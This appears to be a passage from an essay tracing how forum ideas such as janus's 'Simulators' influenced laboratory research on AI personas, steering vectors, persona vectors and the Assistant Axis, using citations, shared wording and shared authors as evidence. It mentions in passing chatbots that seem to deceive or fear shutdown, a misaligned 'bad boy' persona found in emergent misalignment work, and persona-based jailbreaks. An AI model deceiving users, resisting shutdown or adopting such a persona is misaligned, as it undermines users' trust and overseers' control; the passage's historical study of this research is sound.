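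$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.7+0.5\times 1}\approx 0.41$$

The 30% is made up, but the lower the true figure, the less a missing citation means.

Reference lists can also mislead about dates. Lu and colleagues date Turner and colleagues' paper on activation addition to October 2024 and Panickssery and colleagues' paper to July 2024, although both first appeared in 2023. Researchers may cite a different version from the one they first read, so a reference can't show whether people at a laboratory first learned of activation addition from a paper, a forum post or a conversation.

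Shared wording is better evidence of a connection when the words are rare. In September 2022, janus used "simulacra" for the characters that appear in a model's text. Eight months later, the preprint *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) used the same word for the characters a chatbot might be playing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) later published the paper in *Nature* as *Role Play with Large Language Models*. A connection is much more likely than two groups choosing such an unusual word independently.

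"Persona" is far more common. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) cites work from 2020 on the "persona background" of a speaker in a dialogue, so the word was in use before janus's essay. Lu and colleagues also cite a separate literature on role-playing, including a benchmark of role-playing ability and models trained to portray historical figures. The word in a paper about personas could have come from any of these.

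Arbitrary details are the most informative about where a method came from. Two teams could easily think of subtracting one average from another independently, but they would be less likely to make the same choices about things that hardly matter. The template that Lu and colleagues used for character traits specified 40 questions per trait and a score from 0 to 100, and their judge was GPT-4.1-mini. Anthropic's procedure for persona vectors used the same number of questions, scale and judge. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the connection, describing their methods as "similar to" those of Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors.

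### Whom the laboratories credit

| Work | Words for the character | Sources credited for the character or persona | Sources credited for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, June 2025 | "A simulated character with consistent traits" | Joshi and colleagues, for related work on personas | Turner, Panickssery, Zou and their colleagues |
| Anthropic's announcement, August 2025 | "Personality", "character traits", "personas" | None named | "Prior research in the field" |
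| Lu and colleagues, January 2026 | The "AI Assistant", a part that the model plays | Shanahan and colleagues; Askell and colleagues | Turner, Panickssery, Arditi and their colleagues |
| Marks and colleagues, February 2026 | "The Assistant", a persona that the network simulates | Andreas, janus, Hubinger, Shanahan, Byrnes and nostalgebraist | No history of the technique |

The second row covers Anthropic's public announcement. The table does not show whom Chen and colleagues credited in their technical paper, because this comparison does not include that paper's reference list.

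Two papers explain where their steering methods came from, and both cite Turner and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues. They share no sources for the idea of a character. This suggests that no single forum essay supplied the language for all this research, since its influence ought to be easier to see if it had.

The forums' direct influence is clearest in the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues write that they "claim no originality" for the ideas and name janus among six earlier sources. They cite janus again, along with Andreas, when they define a persona.

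Some of the essay's imagery is also close to janus's. In the view that the essay compares to an operating system, the network is a "simulation engine" that no more controls the Assistant for its own ends than the laws of physics control people. janus had used physics to make the same distinction between a simulator and the things it simulates. Since the essay also explicitly cites *Simulators*, it is reasonable to conclude that *Simulators* influenced it directly.

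It is harder to say how much janus's work contributed, because Marks and colleagues don't divide the credit among the six sources. Andreas had already argued that beliefs and goals belong to the author a model is imitating, so his paper could have supplied much of the theory without janus. The name "Assistant" and the fourteen-conversation prompt came from Askell and colleagues, whom Marks and colleagues credit separately.

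### From a forum to *Nature* to the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues cite neither *Simulators* nor any other forum post among their paper's 37 references. They cite Shanahan and colleagues for the claim that predicting text enables a model to play characters.

Murray Shanahan, who has worked at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, wrote the *Nature* paper with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. They wanted a way to describe chatbots in everyday psychological terms without attributing human characteristics to them. They applied the idea of role-play to two difficult cases, chatbots that seem to deceive and chatbots that seem self-aware. Shanahan explains a chatbot's apparent fear of being shut down, for instance, as role-play of the threatened AI familiar from science fiction.

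The comparison with an actor is limited because an actor usually studies one part in advance, while a chatbot has no single part fixed at the start. In a section called "Simulacra and Simulation", *Role-Play with Large Language Models* therefore compares the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. At any point, many characters are consistent with the conversation, and each new line makes some more likely and others less likely. The preprint calls this range of possibilities a "superposition of simulacra".

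Shanahan confirms the connection that the vocabulary suggests, writing in Imperial College London's *Large Language Models* that the role-play perspective "draws heavily on" janus's essay *Simulators*. This is much stronger evidence than a citation because it is an author's own account of where an idea came from. There is therefore a documented indirect route from *Simulators* to Lu and colleagues, through the paper in *Nature*.

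The second step is weaker than the first, because Lu and colleagues cite Shanahan and colleagues for a general claim and don't say that Shanahan's paper shaped their experiments. They mostly use the language of theater, describing the model as playing the part of the Assistant and asking how reliably it stays in character. This is closer to Shanahan's description of the model as a performer than to janus's comparison with physics.

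The *Nature* paper's picture of simulation also has sources other than janus. The preprint describes the possible continuations of a conversation as a branching tree, or "multiverse", and credits this image to a 2021 work by Reynolds and McDonell. Reynolds and McDonell, two of Shanahan's co-authors, had been writing about language models in related terms before *Simulators* appeared.

Publication in a journal gave later researchers something more conventional to cite than a pseudonymous forum post. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* describes a language model as a simulator that absorbed countless simulacra during pre-training. This is janus's vocabulary, but the paper credits the "simulacra and simulator framing" to Shanahan and colleagues. A paper that doesn't cite janus may therefore still use janus's ideas, and a reader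 would have to trace the citations one step further back to find the forum.

### Where OpenAI's personas may have come from

The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues, whose references don't include janus, Andreas, Shanahan or Askell. They cite six posts from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so a reluctance to cite forums doesn't explain the omissions. One of the posts, written by nostalgebraist in 2020, introduced the "logit lens", a way of reading a model's internal vectors as vocabulary tokens. Wang and colleagues used it to help interpret the latents.

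The other five posts report technical findings. In one, Engels and colleagues found that a single steering vector could reproduce much of the effect of a particular fine-tuning run. Because the OpenAI team cited forum posts, the absence of *Simulators* is somewhat more informative here than in Lu and colleagues' paper, but it is still only weak evidence that nobody on the team had the essay in mind.

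Wang and colleagues rely mainly on Joshi and colleagues for earlier work on personas. Joshi and colleagues suggested that a model learns a mixture of more and less truthful personas from its pre-training text and infers from the context which one to adopt. They found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated ones. This is like emergent misalignment in reverse, since narrow training on good answers seems to select a generally better character. OpenAI could have taken all the persona theory it needed from this hypothesis.

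However, Wang and colleagues don't claim that Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis influenced their work. They write that research on steering vectors "guided our approach", but introduce the hypothesis as "in line with our findings", an agreement they might have noticed only after getting their results.

The word "persona" may have come from the models' output. Wang and colleagues' contribution statement credits Ryan Chi with discovering the "bad boy" persona in the chains of thought. Researchers had also been studying jailbreaks that assign a model a persona since at least 2023. The team could therefore have put the word in a title without drawing on a theory of simulators.

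This explains "persona" better than it explains "simulated character", a term that implies something about what the network is doing. The simulated-character idea could have reached OpenAI's team informally. Wang and colleagues thank Evan Hubinger, Jack Lindsey, Sam Marks and Owain Evans, among others, for feedback. Lindsey and Marks later wrote the persona selection essay with Olah, and they list a 2023 work by Hubinger and colleagues as one of its predecessors. So several people who knew the idea well commented on OpenAI's research. Their feedback is not public, and the acknowledgement shows only that they were in contact with the team.

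### Anthropic's Assistant of 2021

Anthropic may instead have invented its language itself. Askell and colleagues' paper came out nine months before the forum essay *Simulators*, so the essay cannot be the source of a term Anthropic was already using.

"Assistant" was also a label for the model's turns in a dialogue before it became part of any theory. Lu and colleagues cite Askell and colleagues when they first mention the "AI Assistant".

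Chris Olah co-wrote both the 2021 paper and the persona selection essay. Jared Kaplan, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, suggested writing the essay, according to its acknowledgements. This overlap makes it very likely that Anthropic's "Assistant" of 2026 comes from its "assistant" of 2021.

In the 2021 paper, Askell and colleagues used "persona" to describe what a prompt did to a model's answers and took no position on where a model's goals reside. The persona selection model includes two further claims, that the network is a different kind of thing from the character and that it learned to simulate such characters from the people in its training text. Andreas and janus made both claims in 2022.

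The rival explanation therefore explains the name well but not the theory. It also doesn't rule out forum influence, because Anthropic's researchers could have started with an ordinary label and later read an essay that changed how they thought about it. Marks and colleagues say they have found the idea useful "over the past few years", which suggests that at least some of them had it well before they named it.

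### One word in an abstract

That remark matters for persona vectors because Lindsey is an author of both works. If he already thought of the Assistant as a simulated character in 2025, the idea was available to Chen and colleagues whether or not they cited anyone for it. But the remark is retrospective and doesn't show when each of the three authors adopted the idea.

The abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper, as shown in search listings, contains the phrase "simulated 'Assistant' persona". Anthropic's announcement of the same research contains neither "simulated" nor "Assistant". It refers to models' "personalities" and "moods", and compares persona vectors to parts of the brain that "light up" when a person's mood changes. Anthropic used the language of popular psychology and neuroscience here, perhaps because it was writing for a wider audience.

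The abstract's wording is a clue to how Chen and colleagues thought about their results, although their method doesn't depend on it. Two of the three words in the phrase were in Askell and colleagues' paper. Only "simulated" points towards the later theory, and it is too common to identify a source. Chen and colleagues could have taken it from Andreas, janus, Shanahan or a conversation at work. A plain statement from Chen or a co-author would be better evidence than comparing more words, but the announcement doesn't contain one.

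### How the method was passed on

Each paper in the method's history shares an author with the next. Alexander Turner is an author of both the activation addition paper and the study by Nina Panickssery and colleagues that averaged over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery then worked on the study of refusal, which Andy Arditi led. Arditi is an author of the persona vectors paper, and so is Lindsey, who later worked on the Assistant Axis.

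Shared authors make independent invention very unlikely, though they don't show who contributed which step. They are better evidence than Anthropic's phrase "prior research in the field", which could cover almost anything. The announcement is more specific on one point. It compares the loss of ability from steering a finished model with Anthropic's own earlier steering results.

Lu and colleagues are much more explicit about their sources. They describe their work as an extension of the persona vectors framework, and activation capping as an adaptation of earlier steering methods. For the difference of means, they cite Marks and Tegmark's study of how models represent true and false statements.

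To extract persona vectors, Anthropic uses opposing system prompts, whereas Panickssery and colleagues used paired answer letters. The nearest precedent among the earlier steering papers is Zou and colleagues' use of honest and dishonest characters, so role-play was already in use by October 2023. Anthropic's researchers needed a reliable way to produce contrasting behaviour, and asking a chat model to act a part is an obvious one. They could have done this without any view about whether the model is always acting.

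### People who worked on both

The people who wrote about characters and the people who built vectors overlapped to a surprising extent, contrary to another assumption of the two-source story. Hubinger co-wrote both Panickssery and colleagues' steering paper and the 2023 work that Marks and colleagues name as a forerunner of their theory. Marks, whom Lu and colleagues cite for the difference of means, is the first author of the persona selection essay. Turner and colleagues thanked janus for comments on an earlier draft.

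Theory and experiments appeared both on the forums and in academic papers, so "forum" and "laboratory" are poor labels for the two lines of work. The forum posts that Wang and colleagues cite report experiments and techniques, several of them about steering or sparse autoencoders. Andreas published his account of simulated authors as an academic paper and tested it by setting a network's activations.

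Both teams draw on nostalgebraist's work. OpenAI's researchers cite the post on the logit lens, and Anthropic's cite *the void*, but neither team cites both.
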